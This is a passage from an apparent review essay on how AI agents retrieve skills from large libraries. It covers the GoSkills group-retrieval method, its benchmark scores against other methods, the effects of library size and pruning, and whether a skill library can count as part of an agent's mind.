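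- The agent with records of earlier attempts requested the identity and the settings at the same time, waited for both, and then requested the profile. The checkout took 915 milliseconds, which was too slow.
- The agent with the skill requested the profile as soon as the identity arrived. The checkout took about 710 milliseconds and passed every test.

Suppose the identity takes 300 milliseconds to fetch, the settings 500 and the profile 400. If the agent waits for both the identity and the settings before requesting the profile, the total is $500 + 400 = 900$ milliseconds. Requesting the profile as soon as the identity arrives reduces the total to $300 + 400 = 700$ milliseconds, because the settings arrive while the agent is still waiting for the profile.

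The skill contained a general rule to make independent requests in parallel, and a further instruction for requests that partly depend on each other. An agent that chose the right skill but applied only its general rule could easily have failed by writing the version that took 915 milliseconds.

### Retrieving skills in groups

An agent may also need several skills together and not know which to start with. *Group of Skills* (Zeng, Huo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by retrieving small groups of skills instead of single ones. Its method, GoSkills, starts from a graph that links related skills, for instance when one prepares the input for another. Before any task arrives, it builds groups of up to three skills. Each group has a lead skill and supporting skills with roles such as "parser" or "checker". GoSkills then links related groups.

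Suppose that an agent has to find suspicious invoices among PDF files and spreadsheets. It writes a short query, and GoSkills proceeds by fixed rules, without calling a language model:

1. It extracts clear requirements from the query, such as file formats and named programs.
2. A keyword search finds four skills. GoSkills collects the groups that contain any of them or match a requirement.
3. It scores each group. Relevance and coverage of the requirements raise the score, while overlap, length and conflicts with the task lower it. The group with the best score that also fits the limits on length becomes the starting point, and GoSkills can add up to two more.
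4. From these groups it selects at most four skills and up to 1,800 characters of each. For the invoices, these might be skills for matching similar names, reading PDFs and handling spreadsheets.
5. It checks which requirements the selected text doesn't mention, and uses any free places for skills that do.

The requirements that remain uncovered are

$$D = F \setminus \bigcup_{s \in B} F_s,$$

where $F$ contains the clear requirements in the query, $B$ the selected skills, and $F_s$ the requirements that the displayed text of skill $s$ mentions. If the query names PDFs, spreadsheets and a file called report.json, and the skills mention only the first two, then $D$ contains report.json.

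The agent receives the result in a fixed format. START names the skill to begin with, SUPPORT lists the other skills with their roles, CHECK contains visible requirements, AVOID lists known conflicts, SKILLS contains the text of the selected skills, and the last field, DEBT, contains $D$.

The table shows average scores with GPT-5.4 on SkillsBench and on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands. The library contained 2,000 skills, except where the agent had no skills or used those supplied with a task.

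| Access to skills | SkillsBench | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 52.8 |
| Skills supplied with the task (SkillsBench) or the whole library (Terminal-Bench 2) | 28.9 | 44.9 |
| Search by embedding | 34.0 | 48.3 |
| Graph of Skills, which retrieves linked skills without groups | 35.7 | 46.1 |
| GoSkills | 39.4 | 60.7 |

GoSkills had the highest average with all six models on these two benchmarks and on ALFWorld. But its advantage over Graph of Skills is uncertain in any single comparison. On SkillsBench with GPT-5.4, GoSkills beat Graph of Skills on 19 tasks, lost on 11 and tied on 57, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.6 to 10.4 points. Part of the gain may come from the format, since giving Graph of Skills the same fields raised its score from 35.7 to 37.2.

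On Terminal-Bench 2, where the library hadn't been built for the tasks, every other way of providing skills did worse than providing none, so a badly chosen skill can hurt an agent's performance more than a missing one.

The low score with supplied skills is surprising. In the SkillsBench study, supplied skills raised the average pass rate by 16.6 points, but here they raised it by only 3.6, less than any search through 2,000 skills did. The instructions also differed. Agents with a search tool had to use it before writing code, while the others opened skill files when they chose to. The comparison therefore can't show how much an agent loses by having to search.

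One pair of runs shows how retrieval can fail even when it finds the right skill. The task was to fill in formulas in a spreadsheet of protein measurements. Both methods retrieved the same spreadsheet skill, but Graph of Skills displayed the beginning of the document, which is mostly about formatting, while GoSkills displayed a later section with the instruction to run a script that recalculates the formulas. The agent with Graph of Skills never ran the script, so its file contained formulas without results and it failed the task. Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to the displayed excerpt, not the choice of starting skill. GoSkills had in fact directed the agent to start with a less suitable skill, about spreadsheets in the cloud.

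### From 200 to 2,000 skills

Zeng and colleagues also varied the size of the library on SkillsBench, again with GPT-5.4. GoSkills had the highest average at all four sizes from 200 to 2,000 skills. It scored 39.9 with 1,000 skills and 39.4 with 2,000, and the agent took almost the same time at every size.

This is good evidence that a tenfold larger library doesn't have to make an agent noticeably worse. But GPT-5.4 never had to choose among 2,000 skills, because GoSkills narrowed them down to four. The test used one model and one benchmark, and its largest library was much smaller than the public collection of 35,554 skill documents that Zhu and colleagues used.

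The method also depends on good descriptions. Blanking half of the information attached to the skills lowered the score from 39.4 to 36.2. Adding 20% more skills with similar wording lowered it only to 38.7. But an agent's own library might be harder to search, with more near-duplicates and less careful descriptions.

### Pruning and merging

Developers can keep the library small instead of improving the search. Merging near-duplicates, as SkillComposer does, removes the skills that are hardest to tell apart. Pruning removes outdated or rarely used skills. But a merged skill may lose the detail that made one of the originals work, and a pruned skill may have been the only one for an unusual task. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* adds that existing systems have no general way to keep the search index and descriptions up to date as skills change.

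Two similar skills can also stay separate if their conditions of use are precise. Skill-V's tested conditions could help keep them apart, although Ma and colleagues developed them to correct how an agent uses skills, not to search large libraries.

### What the agent can tell from its own library

Suppose an agent searches its library for a suitable skill for each of 100 tasks, half of which match a stored skill. It correctly finds nothing for 45 of the 50 tasks without a match, but it also overlooks the skill for 20 of the 50 tasks with one. It therefore concludes 65 times that it has no suitable skill, and 20 of those conclusions, almost a third, are wrong because the search missed a skill that was in the library.

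This also weakens the argument that a library is part of the agent's mind. Clark and Chalmers require Otto's notebook to be reliably available when he needs it. If Otto usually couldn't find the museum's address in his notebook, it would be odd to say he had known it all along. By this standard, an agent doesn't yet know a skill it usually overlooks, even if the skill's file has no errors.

Better search software can close some of this gap, and the software is part of the agent too. But GoSkills' DEBT field, which looks like a statement of what the agent lacks, can miss the agent's actual weakness. In one task about electricity prices, it listed report.json because no displayed skill mentioned that file. Neither of the two agents that Zeng and colleagues compared on this task opened a skill document, and both did the calculation with their own code. One passed. The other, which had used GoSkills,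 failed because its calculation missed the required cost by slightly more than the permitted 0.01%.
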